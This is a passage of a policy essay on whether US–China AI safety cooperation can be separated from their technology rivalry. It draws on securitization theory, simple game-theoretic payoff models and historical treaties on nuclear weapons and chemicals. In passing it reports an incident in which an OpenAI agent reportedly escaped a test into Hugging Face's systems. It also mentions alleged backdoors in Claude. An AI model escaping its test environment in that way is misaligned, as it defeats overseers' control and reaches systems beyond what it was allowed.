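By 2026 each side was also calling the other's AI products dangerous. China's National Vulnerability Database reported what it described as a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, in Anthropic's model Claude. The Chinese technology company Alibaba then banned its employees from using Claude, according to Xiao. US officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, including open-weight ones. They also restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and network-connected power inverters.

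Accusations of distillation follow the same pattern. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, a White House memorandum alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", based mainly in China, to extract the abilities of US models. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's Commerce Ministry called such proposals a double standard and "AI hegemonism".

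US officials see the testing of chips before export to China as a safeguard, but Fudan University reports that the testing increased Chinese fears that someone might tamper with the chips or install a backdoor. A safety agreement that relied on one side testing the other's equipment would raise the same fear.

The allegations may still be true, and officials may make them in good faith. Software does contain backdoors, and companies do distil each other's models. Securitization theory concerns what happens after someone makes an allegation. Alibaba, for example, could have treated a flaw in Claude as a fault for Anthropic to repair, as companies do with most software, but it banned the product instead.

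### Both framings grew in 2026

Sears completed his work before his death in March 2023, so the events of 2026 are a fair test of it. All three of the influences he identified favoured treating AI as a national threat. The distribution of power was unstable. In March 2026, the best US model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a public ranking of models. According to China Focus, think tanks concerned with security competition had more influence on AI policy in Washington than researchers concerned with safety. Trump also believed in winning the contest with China.

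The framing of AI as a national threat grew, as the allegations and the November rule on rented compute show, but so did the framing of it as a common threat. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. By the end of 2026 the two presidents had agreed on a government dialogue and a channel for alerts about serious incidents. The prediction failed if crowding out means that talk of a shared danger fades when talk of a national one rises.

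A more careful version of the argument may hold, because both trends could have the same cause. More capable models give a government more reason to fear both its rival and the models themselves. Xiao mentions an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and in which an open Chinese model helped to contain it. Such events could raise concern about common dangers even while the rivalry keeps that concern lower than it would otherwise be. Nobody can observe how much concern there would be without the rivalry, so the events of 2026 cannot settle the question.

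The two governments' measures are better evidence of how they treat AI than their statements are. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 25 statements by government agencies, technical organisations and media, found both language about adversaries, which justifies extraordinary measures, and language about risks, which supports prevention through ordinary regulation. In 2026 the two governments mostly used the first kind about each other and the second about AI. Washington extended its chip licensing to data centres around the world to counter China. For the common danger, the two governments chose a dialogue and an alert channel, which are ordinary diplomacy. Their agreement on human involvement in major military operations goes further, but it does not restrict chips or training. On this reading, the governments still treated AI as a common threat, but most of the exceptional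 measures were aimed at the national one.

Ordinary measures may still be useful. Deogin points out that most technologies never become matters of survival, and that governments manage them through standards, tests and expert advice. Exchange and notification can work in the same way, even if the United States and China do not see AI as an imminent threat to humanity's survival.

Cooperation against a third party does not fit well into either of Sears's two framings. Bessent said the planned talks were meant to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Each government can accept this goal on purely national grounds, without putting humanity above the nation, because terrorists with a powerful model would threaten both countries.

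### Explanations after the fact

The theory fits the events of 2026 so easily that it may be too flexible. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, complain that scholars have neglected failed attempts at securitization and explained them ad hoc. They see no successful case yet in nuclear weapons or climate change, while Deogin counts non-proliferation as at least a partial success. If scholars can disagree about which cases succeeded, and can choose among three influences to explain each result, they can make the theory fit almost any history. E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* makes a related complaint about the field's methods.

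Sears's account would be easier to test if it ruled something out, such as an agreement to let inspectors into AI data centres while both countries were still tightening their export controls. That agreement would be strong evidence against the account, because the national framing would have failed to prevent even an exceptional measure.

States may also fail to act for reasons other than rivalry. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) offers another explanation for their failure to restrain nuclear weapons. When the weapons were new, people disagreed about how dangerous they were. By the time most people agreed, states had organised their defences around them. The weapons also seem to make major wars rarer, which benefits people alive now, while much of the risk falls on later generations. If AI follows this course, governments could fail to restrain it even without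 a rival to fear.

Another objection is that what governments say about AI may not match their policy. They can call it a common threat abroad while doing little about it at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, mainly represented China in international discussions and did not appear set up to test frontier models. Conversely, China Focus found that joint research by US and Chinese experts on AI governance intensified while official cooperation broke down.

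Leaders may also talk about national security because they face real incentives to compete. Aschenbrenner thought that an arms control treaty on superintelligence would be unstable, since a country that broke it could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If that is true, describing AI as a common threat would not make the treaty safer to sign.

### How framing changes the payoffs

Securitization theory adds to linkage theory by explaining how such incentives can change. The safety deal in the earlier example (*C* = 3 for compliance, *T* = 5 for cheating and *P* = 1 after a breakdown) held if patience, *d*, was at least 0.50. Suppose the victim receives 0 in the round when the other side cheats.

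Now suppose that each government comes to see the other as a threat, and so subtracts from its own payoff a share *w* of whatever the other receives. Then *C* = 3 − 3*w*, *T* = 5 and *P* = 1 − *w*, and the condition for keeping the deal becomes

*d* ≥ (2 + 3*w*) / (4 + *w*).

At *w* = 0.25, the deal needs a patience of 0.65, and at *w* = 0.5 it needs 0.78. At *w* = 1, when each government cares only about being ahead, no amount of patience is enough.

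Framing AI as a common threat would instead lower *P*, which might fall from 1 to −1 if both governments came to believe that a breakdown could lead to disaster. With *w* at zero, the deal then needs a patience of only 2/6, or about 0.33. If both framings grow at once, with *w* at 0.25 and *P* at −1, the threshold is 2.75/5.75, or about 0.48, which is close to where it started. These numbers are also invented, but they show how fear of a rival and fear of AI could both rise a good deal without making a safety agreement much easier or harder to sustain.

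How governments frame an issue can also determine whether it is separable. In May 2026 Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". If Washington would no longer want the talks after losing that lead, they are not separable from the technology contest. But Bessent may have been reassuring a US audience, and a government that feared an AI disaster enough would want the talks whoever was ahead.

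But however the two governments frame the threat from AI, safety cooperation and their contest involve the same technology. An inspector who counts chips to check a safety agreement also learns how much compute the other country has.

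## The case that AI safety cannot be separated, premise by premise

The overlap argument generalises from cases like that of the inspector who counts chips. In its strongest form it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A safety agreement worth having must limit or inspect frontier capabilities.
2. Those capabilities rest on chips, models and know-how.
3. Chips, models and know-how are the means by which the two states compete.
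4. States do not accept limits on the means of a rivalry while it lasts.
5. So AI safety cannot be separated from the rivalry.

The premises show only that the two states will not sign a worthwhile agreement while the rivalry lasts. But if they will sign one only once the rivalry has ended, safety cannot be separated from it.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, come close to defending the whole argument. They hold that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapons, and that states compete over the compute, chip factories, talent and energy that go into it. Arms control works by counting and capping weapons, so they consider it useless for AI. They conclude that the United States should deny China the technology and give up on agreements.

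### Must an agreement limit or inspect capabilities?

The case for the first premise is that knowing about a danger does not remove it. Two governments could compare test methods and alert each other to accidents while their companies trained ever more dangerous models.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how restraint might reduce the risk of catastrophe when two countries are developing AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If both race, the chance of a catastrophe in the model is 80%. If both pause for 12 months and continue their safety research, it is 27%. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, and the benefit depends heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country reaches the goal. With a 24-month pause, the chance is 7% on that assumption, but 79% if the second country carries on to the same goal.

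Exchange and notification may be worth having even if they achieve much less than a pause. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligent system. So a government can want its rival's models to be worse than its own and still want its rival's safeguards to work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points to many kinds of cooperation that don't directly limit capabilities and are largely independent, so one can fail without ending the rest. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that Washington can have a security interest here without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing down.

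China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) calls a channel for reporting incidents "self-enforcing", because both countries are vulnerable and each needs only one empowered official to run it. That seems too strong, because vulnerability gives a government good reason to want the other side's alerts but less reason to send alerts that would embarrass it.

Defenders of the premise can reply that small measures matter mainly as steps towards limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes starting with communication channels and information exchanges and ending with a formal agreement. Before the summit of September 2026, the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) suggested that any agreements might be superficial but could start something larger. But small measures could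 also become a substitute for larger ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes governments that all say they support "responsible AI" while they delay or weaken concrete constraints.

Much of this disagreement is about what "worth having" means. The premise is plausible if it means "enough to prevent a catastrophe", because an alert may come too late to help, but probably false if it means "better than nothing". The conclusion is about safety cooperation in general, so it follows only if the premise is also true in the second sense.

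### Capability and use

Few people would dispute the premise that frontier capabilities depend on chips, models and know-how, but it matters because it determines what negotiators would have to limit. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers capping the compute developers may use to train a model. Finke notes that even a cap below current levels would not stop progress, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. An agreement meant to stop progress would therefore also have to cover know-how, which inspectors cannot count.

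But some risks depend more on how people use AI than on how capable it is. A mediocre model connected to a nuclear command system could do more harm than an excellent one that writes advertisements. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that a human must make any decision to use a nuclear weapon, without having to limit chips or models. Trump and Xi's later agreement on human involvement in major military operations didn't require such limits either.

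Rules on how AI is used are easy to separate from the rivalry because they don't limit the technology itself, but that also makes them hard to verify. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with nothing for an inspector to see. A government that wanted proof of compliance would have to examine the other side's models and the computers that run them, which are what the two countries are competing over. It may not always need proof, since a government that fears an accidental nuclear war has its own reasons to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons.

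### How much the technology overlaps

Statements from both governments support the third premise. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that Trump said in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins," and argued that winning would also help to deal with the risks. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* (May 2026) reports that Bessent said in April it was "game over" if the United States did not win in AI, and that Xi called AI "epoch-defining".

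Some proposals for AI safety would use chip restrictions directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would keep China from the frontier by restricting its access to chips. This partnership could also become the main body for monitoring frontier AI, as in arms control. China would then have to accept monitoring by the same group that was restricting its access to chips.

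The objection is that safety and competition can overlap to different degrees. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) agree that the two are "deeply intertwined", but reject the idea that the US and China must either compete on everything or share everything. Both countries want humanity to survive, and their interests diverge mainly over who gains more. Even then, the same event can be both a competitive threat and a benefit. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, Trump called it a wake-up call for US industry and also said that Americans would benefit from its efficiency.

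The May 2026 article adds that Chinese experts tend to see AI as a source of economic growth, closer to nuclear power than to nuclear weapons. If they are right, one country's progress need not harm the other, although economic growth also funds the military.

A defender of the premise can answer that nobody knows how to separate the harmless part. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University says in the same article that data for monitoring safety is hard to distinguish from information that matters for development. Both countries could adopt common measures of dangerous behaviour and keep their results to themselves. They would leak less, but neither would learn how the other's models had scored.

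The premise is most convincing when applied to chips, because the same chips can train a dangerous model and a profitable one. It is much less convincing when applied to a shared definition of what counts as a dangerous test result.

### Relative gains

The fourth premise rests on the fear that a limit may hurt one side more than the other. Trump expressed this fear in November 2026, when he said he was open to guardrails as long as regulation did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" to China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Dodge and Hochberg expect China to join an agreement only if its leaders see a comparative advantage in it. They cite the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that adversaries with different strategic cultures cannot agree on meaningful arms control.

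Political scientists debated this fear around 1990 as the problem of relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with another state. Liberal institutionalists held that states can cooperate without a world government if all of them benefit and institutions help to deter cheating. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that they misunderstood what states fear. A state may turn down a deal that would benefit it because its partner would gain more and could later use the difference against it. Grieco expressed this by taking a state's payoff and subtracting a multiple of the gap in its partner's favour, which has the same effect as the weight *w* in the earlier example.

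*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies a similar formula to AI. A country's security equals its own capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. This is true, but the fourth premise also has to rule out limits on both countries. If the coefficient is 1 and both countries give up the same amount of capability, the losses cancel and neither becomes less secure. Even a government that cares only about its relative position has no reason to fear an equal pause that both sides keep, though it has reason to fear unequal terms or a secret breach.

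Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to their preferences. In Powell's model, a rival's larger gain matters if the rival could use it to attack. When war is too damaging to be worth fighting, the same states can cooperate without any change in their preferences. War between the United States and China would be ruinous because both have nuclear weapons, so Powell's result suggests that they can cooperate. That would no longer hold if AI let one side win with few losses, for example by finding and disabling the other's nuclear forces.

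Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter less when more states are involved. This does little to ease the problem between the US and China, because together they have about 90% of the world's frontier computing power. Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the original situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

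An alert channel may not be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country gets 3 if both send alerts and 1 if neither does, while a country that only receives alerts gets 2 and one that only sends them gets 0. If one country is reporting, the other does better by reporting too, since it gets 3 instead of 2. If each country subtracts a quarter of the other's payoff from its own, reporting is still better, at 2.25 against 2. Silence becomes the better response to a reporting country only when the share subtracted rises above a third. The safety deal in the earlier example, however, is a prisoner's dilemma, and subtracting a quarter raises the patience the countries need to sustain it from 0.50 to 0.65.

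In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell's model left out other reasons to worry about relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. But this leaves Grieco's argument largely intact when there are two dominant rivals.

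### What restraint costs in the rivalry

The fourth premise is false as a universal claim, because the United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Dodge and Hochberg reply that the Soviets often cheated and that AI is harder to control because weapons and ordinary business use the same technology. Both points make limits on AI less likely, but neither rules them out.

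They say that compute does not lend itself to inspections or ceilings, yet they want Washington to control chips, access to cloud computing and even chips already "in the wild". These positions are in tension, because a government able to track chips that closely could do some of the counting that a ceiling requires. It would still need Beijing's consent to inspect data centres in China.

Adding a cost to the earlier safety deal (*C* = 3 for complying, *T* = 5 for cheating, *P* = 1 after a breakdown) shows how much the rivalry matters. Suppose that complying now also costs a state *k* per round in the rivalry, perhaps because it gives up a model that would have strengthened its army. It pays this cost only while it complies, so *C* becomes 3 − *k* and the other payoffs stay the same. The condition for keeping the deal becomes

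*d* ≥ (5 − (3 − *k*)) / (5 − 1) = (2 + *k*) / 4.

The table's last column gives the longest time cheating could go unanswered before the deal stopped being worth keeping. It assumes that a government values a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit this year.

| Cost in the rivalry, *k* | Value of complying, per round | Patience needed | Longest time before a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 6.6 years |
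| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 2.7 years |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | no deal holds |

At *k* = 2, complying is worth no more to the state than a breakdown, so the state gains nothing by being patient. Below 2, the higher *k* is, the sooner the other side has to detect cheating and respond.

The same limit can affect the two countries differently. If it slows the leader and lets the follower catch up, *k* might be 1 for the leader and −1 for the follower. The follower would then need a patience of only 0.25, but the deal would still fail unless the leader's patience reached 0.75.

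Each government acts on what it believes *k* to be. Dodge and Hochberg think a general slowdown would favour China because China is behind. According to Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese strategists are sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior partner, and officials worry about being locked into second-tier status. Both fears could be right, but about different agreements, since a pause that both sides keep preserves the US lead and one that only Washington keeps erodes it. If each government fears the version that is worse for it, both need more patience than the terms would require.

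An exit clause could reduce these fears. Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. The fastest that any company has built a frontier data centre so far is roughly four months, so a country outside the agreement could not easily overtake its members before they were free to respond. But the clause also makes it easier to leave for bad reasons.

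In Gan's model, intense rivalry does not by itself rule out restraint. In the main example, each country values full control over the outcome four times as much as everything else it would keep by surviving. Even so, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each, compared with 1.0 for a race. A secret advance that the other side fails to answer is worth 3.2, so each is tempted to cheat. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts development and the cheating country gets only 1.0, as in a race. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to remove the temptation, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

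Both countries will accept such an agreement only if the monitoring it needs costs no more than either gains from cooperating. This condition becomes harder to meet during a pause, because compute keeps growing and a country that secretly resumed development could advance faster. In the example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. Monitoring therefore has to find a breach sooner, which costs more, and after 18.9 months the agreement is no longer worthwhile. If the trailing country had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause. The agreement would never begin, because it is worthwhile only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months.

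Gan's result is optimistic because it counts only the resources that monitoring uses. As Gan acknowledges, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argued that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can itself endanger a state. A country that lets inspectors into its data centres may reveal what it has and where to attack it. That exposure would be part of *k*, which could then be positive for both countries even if the limits were equal.

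### Where the argument still applies

The overlap argument is strongest against a limit on training compute, where *k* could be high for any government that expects AI to decide the rivalry. Even so, the premises support "very difficult" rather than "impossible". A government that came to fear a catastrophe more would expect to lose more from a breakdown, and so could accept a higher *k*.

A duty to test models is a less clear case. If each country tests its own models against a common standard and keeps the results, the main disadvantage in the rivalry is some delay. If foreign inspectors have to confirm the results, they would need access to the models, and the disadvantage could approach that of a ceiling.

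For exchange and notification, *k* should usually be close to zero, as long as experts leave out know-how that also improves models. It could be negative, since a warning from a rival might help a country contain an accident of its own.

The two governments' choices in 2026 mostly fit this pattern. Just before meeting Xi in September, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But the two presidents agreed on the alert channel that month. In November Trump warned against robust AI regulation, days after Washington moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The only restraint Trump and Xi agreed on that month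 was their rule on military use.

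## Whether AI is unique: climate, nuclear testing, nuclear fuel and chemicals

AI is not the first technology that states have tried to limit together while competing over it. Since 1946, governments have repeatedly negotiated over materials, machines and knowledge that they were also withholding from one another. If the overlap argument is right that states cannot agree on limits to technology they compete over, these negotiations should have failed. Their results range from complete failure to treaties that almost every country has joined.

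### Climate: little overlap and a break anyway

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions and reports on its progress. The United States and China compete over the equipment that helps meet those targets. Chinese companies make most of the world's solar panels and batteries, and in May 2024 the Biden administration announced tariffs of 100% on Chinese electric cars and 50% on Chinese solar cells.

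This overlap is loose, because a country can meet an emissions target with solar panels from any country, or without using solar panels at all. The United States has made many of its cuts by burning gas instead of coal. A stricter target also increases demand for the contested goods, whereas a ceiling on training compute would reduce demand for chips. Each government worries about paying more for climate policy than the other, but it would worry about this even if neither country made solar panels.

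Climate cooperation should therefore have been easy to compartmentalize, and Washington tried to do so. John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, made it a condition that the two countries keep climate separate from their other disputes, but a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the idea early on, according to the Asia Society. On 1 September 2021, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, told Kerry by video link that the United States saw their joint climate efforts as an "oasis". *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out* reported that Wang said a desert surrounded it and "the oasis could be desertified very soon". The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2021) reported that this would happen "sooner or later". Wang also asked Washington to stop treating China as a threat and a rival.

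Two months later the countries issued a joint declaration at the Glasgow climate conference, so climate cooperation survived for a while. Then, in August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China responded by suspending the climate talks, along with several military and police contacts. US diplomats still cite this as a case of Beijing manipulating dialogue for political gain, according to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*. The article says China ended the talks, but they resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali in November.

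Beijing broke off the climate talks to gain leverage in a dispute about Taiwan, not because of solar panels or any other shared technology. It could do the same with a channel for AI incidents that has no bearing on chips. A small overlap between cooperation and the technology contest therefore doesn't protect cooperation, and if AI talks break down, the overlap need not be the reason. The longer interruptions in climate cooperation came from Washington, which has left the Paris Agreement twice under Trump, mostly for domestic reasons.

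### Nuclear testing: banning an act and leaving the weapons

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids them everywhere. Neither treaty requires states to give up warheads, limit their uranium or reveal weapon designs.

The 1963 and 1996 test ban treaties ban nuclear explosions, which other countries can detect from outside. An explosion in the air spreads fallout across borders, and one underground sends out seismic waves. In 1963 negotiators banned only the tests they could check from a distance. They left out underground tests, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell small tests from earthquakes. The 1996 treaty included underground tests.

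Nuclear testing still overlapped considerably with the rivalry, because weapon designers rely on tests to develop new warheads. A ban also preserves the lead in experience of the country that has tested more. By 1996 the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and China 45, yet both signed the new treaty on the day it opened for signature. China's signature is evidence that a country that is behind will sometimes accept limits, although China had just completed a last series of tests and its weapons no longer depended on further ones. An AI developer that is behind has no obvious comparable point at which it has trained enough models.

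The Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, failed to adopt the 1996 treaty by consensus. Johnson's commentary *The CD* presents this failure as part of a wider crisis. Australia then took the draft to the UN General Assembly, which approved it. The treaty has never entered into force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

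Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, attributes the 1963 test ban treaty to fear. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that US–Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Within about nine months of the crisis, the two countries had agreed on a hotline and the test ban. China never went through such a crisis with a rival, and McGuire expects it to treat any limit on AI as arms control. Some strategists in China have called arms control a "struggle", in which the strongest states try to keep their lead over the rest.

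In 1959 both superpowers signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions on that continent and allows inspections, so "nothing substantive" is slightly too strong. But Antarctica had little military value to either side, which fits the idea that states first give up what they need least. Jeffrey Ding also expects real momentum on AI safety cooperation only after a tragic accident, and mentions the global standards that followed the Bhopal chemical disaster of 1984 and the Chernobyl meltdown of 1986.

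### The Baruch Plan: the contested technology itself

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a US plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to the plants that produced the explosive material. It would license and inspect all other atomic activities, and do enough research to stay ahead of any government. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge in stages.

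In this case, the agreement and the rivalry concerned almost exactly the same things. The authority would have governed the materials and knowledge that the United States was keeping secret and the Soviet Union was trying to obtain, partly through spies. Seven weeks after Baruch's speech, President Truman signed a law that stopped the sharing of atomic secrets, even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. The sequence resembles November 2026, when Washington promoted a dialogue on superintelligence and restricted Chinese access to chips within a week of each other.

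The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, then work out controls. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the US plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent, the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The overlap led the two sides to argue over whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Under the US plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. If the plan had then collapsed, the Americans would have kept their know-how, and the Soviets would have lost time they could have spent acquiring it. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. A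 ceiling on training compute would raise the same problem, since one side would have to stop or open its data centres to inspectors first.

The Baruch Plan's failure is consistent with the overlap argument but doesn't prove it. It is a single case, and the plan may also have failed because neither Truman nor Stalin fully supported international control. If Stalin was determined to have a bomb, a plan with less overlap would not have stopped him either.

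The failure wasn't permanent either. In 1957 both countries were founding members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects it. In the 1960s they drafted a treaty together to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. By then both had large arsenals, and neither wanted more countries to get the bomb.

### Nuclear fuel: a right to technology that suppliers withhold

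That treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, is a bargain between countries with and without nuclear weapons. Countries without them promise never to acquire any and accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties agree to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for that purpose.

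The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for a bomb. The isotope that sustains a chain reaction makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Most power reactors need about 4%, while a bomb typically uses about 90%. By the standard formula for enrichment work, getting to 4% takes about three-quarters of the effort of getting to 90%. So a country can do most of the enrichment needed for a bomb while exercising its right to reactor fuel.

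India demonstrated the problem in 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had not joined the treaty, but the explosion alarmed exporters about all their nuclear sales. The next year the main suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on what to withhold. Members of this Nuclear Suppliers Group license nuclear exports and are especially reluctant to sell enrichment technology, even to countries that have joined the treaty.

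Many developing countries therefore feel that the Group takes back part of what Article IV gave them. An Indian think tank, the IDSA (2008), wrote that the Group, or "London club", had a "somewhat dubious existence" for years before it acquired a comprehensive mandate after the Cold War. It found that all supplier groups were struggling to show that they were no longer secretive. Indian experts had reason to be critical because India was a target of these controls, but the complaint is also common among the treaty's members.

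The treaty and the Group have coexisted for half a century, which shows that states can regulate a technology together while restricting its trade. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so; today nine do. Other factors, including alliances that protected countries without their own bombs, may explain part of that difference. Brundage and Werner add that US and Soviet commercial interests competed to sell nuclear power technology to developing countries while their governments were signing arms control agreements.

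But neither superpower had to give up its own weapons or fuel plants. They agreed to deny the bomb to others, which is similar to Bessent's aim of keeping AI models from "non-state actors". The treaty is good evidence that two rivals can jointly withhold a contested technology from third parties, but much weaker evidence about whether they would accept limits on what they want from each other.

### Chemicals: trade and denial in the same treaty system

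The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans chemical weapons entirely and provides for inspections of ordinary chemical plants, because many of the ingredients have legitimate uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and textile dyes but is one step away from mustard gas. The drafters therefore defined chemical weapons mainly by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose.

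Export controls on these chemicals are older than the treaty. In 1984 UN investigators found that Iraq had used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran, and Iraq had bought some of the ingredients legally, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). McCormack's *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* recounts that Australia put eight chemicals under licence. In June 1985 it invited other exporting countries to its embassy in Brussels so that buyers could not go to whichever country had the weakest rules. Fifteen states attended the first meeting of what became the Australia Group. By the early 1990s its list had grown to 54 chemicals.

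The Group has no treaty, and each member applies its own licensing law. Members wanted to slow the spread of chemical weapons and to avoid the embarrassment West Germany suffered when its companies were found to have helped with a Libyan weapons plant. McCormack cites the British researcher Julian Perry Robinson's view that the controls also encouraged new suppliers in Asia and Latin America, a side effect US chipmakers would recognise. The new suppliers charged more, however, and could not supply the same quantities.

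Both sides of the dispute can cite the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article I forbids parties to help anyone, in any way, to make chemical weapons, so an exporter can cite it when refusing to sell thiodiglycol. The buyer can complain under *Article XI Economic and Technological Development*, which bars parties from keeping restrictions among themselves that impede peaceful trade in chemistry and are incompatible with their treaty obligations. Article XI also requires parties to review their national trade rules.

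*Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Zanders and French, 1999) said that the two articles had come to symbolise the opposite expectations of industrialised and developing countries. The treaty's list of controlled chemicals overlaps only partly with the Australia Group's, so members of the Group also restrict chemicals that the treaty does not list. The OPCW, which carries out the treaty, calls upholding the ban while promoting trade a "very delicate balancing-act".

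### The assurance of 1992

This dispute was still unresolved in June 1992, after diplomats had discussed a ban for three decades and settled most of the text. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), written by the chairman of the talks, lists four subjects that still lacked consensus, including whether parties could keep export controls against each other. Developing countries had reason to object to these controls, since they might open their chemical plants to inspectors and still be unable to buy the chemicals they wanted.

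On 6 August 1992 the members of the Australia Group promised the conference that they would review their controls on chemicals and equipment "with the aim of removing such measures for the benefit of States Parties" that fully complied with the treaty. An editorial of September 1993, *The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, quotes the pledge and describes the Group as a stop-gap until inspections had created enough confidence that no party was seeking chemical weapons. Exporters could then monitor the trade without obstructing it.

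The assurance eased the dispute by making the denial of exports conditional. Exporters withheld chemicals because they couldn't be sure what a buyer would do with them. The treaty's declarations and inspections would reduce that uncertainty, so a country that joined and complied could expect better access over time. The chairman's note describes the arrangement as "evolutionary", with trade and verification developing together, so no exporter had to lift controls on the day it signed.

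Exporters gave up very little. Their pledge was an aim rather than an obligation, it had no deadline, and members could still decide for themselves which countries were complying. In November 1992 a British member of parliament asked whether countries that signed the treaty should remain subject to the Group's controls. The minister, Douglas Hogg, replied that the Group would review its work for consistency with the treaty and that Britain would seek to "maintain effective controls" (Hansard, 1992).

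The assurance was enough for the text to go through, and 130 states signed in January 1993. But according to McCormack, the talks would not have finished in 1992 without a complete draft that Australia had presented in March, which offered a compromise on every open issue. Until then, negotiators had taken the unresolved issues one at a time, and delegations had refused to move on any of them. McCormack admits to focusing on Australia's achievements, but the point about method is plausible. In this case, progress came from combining issues rather than separating them, as Sebenius's theory allows.

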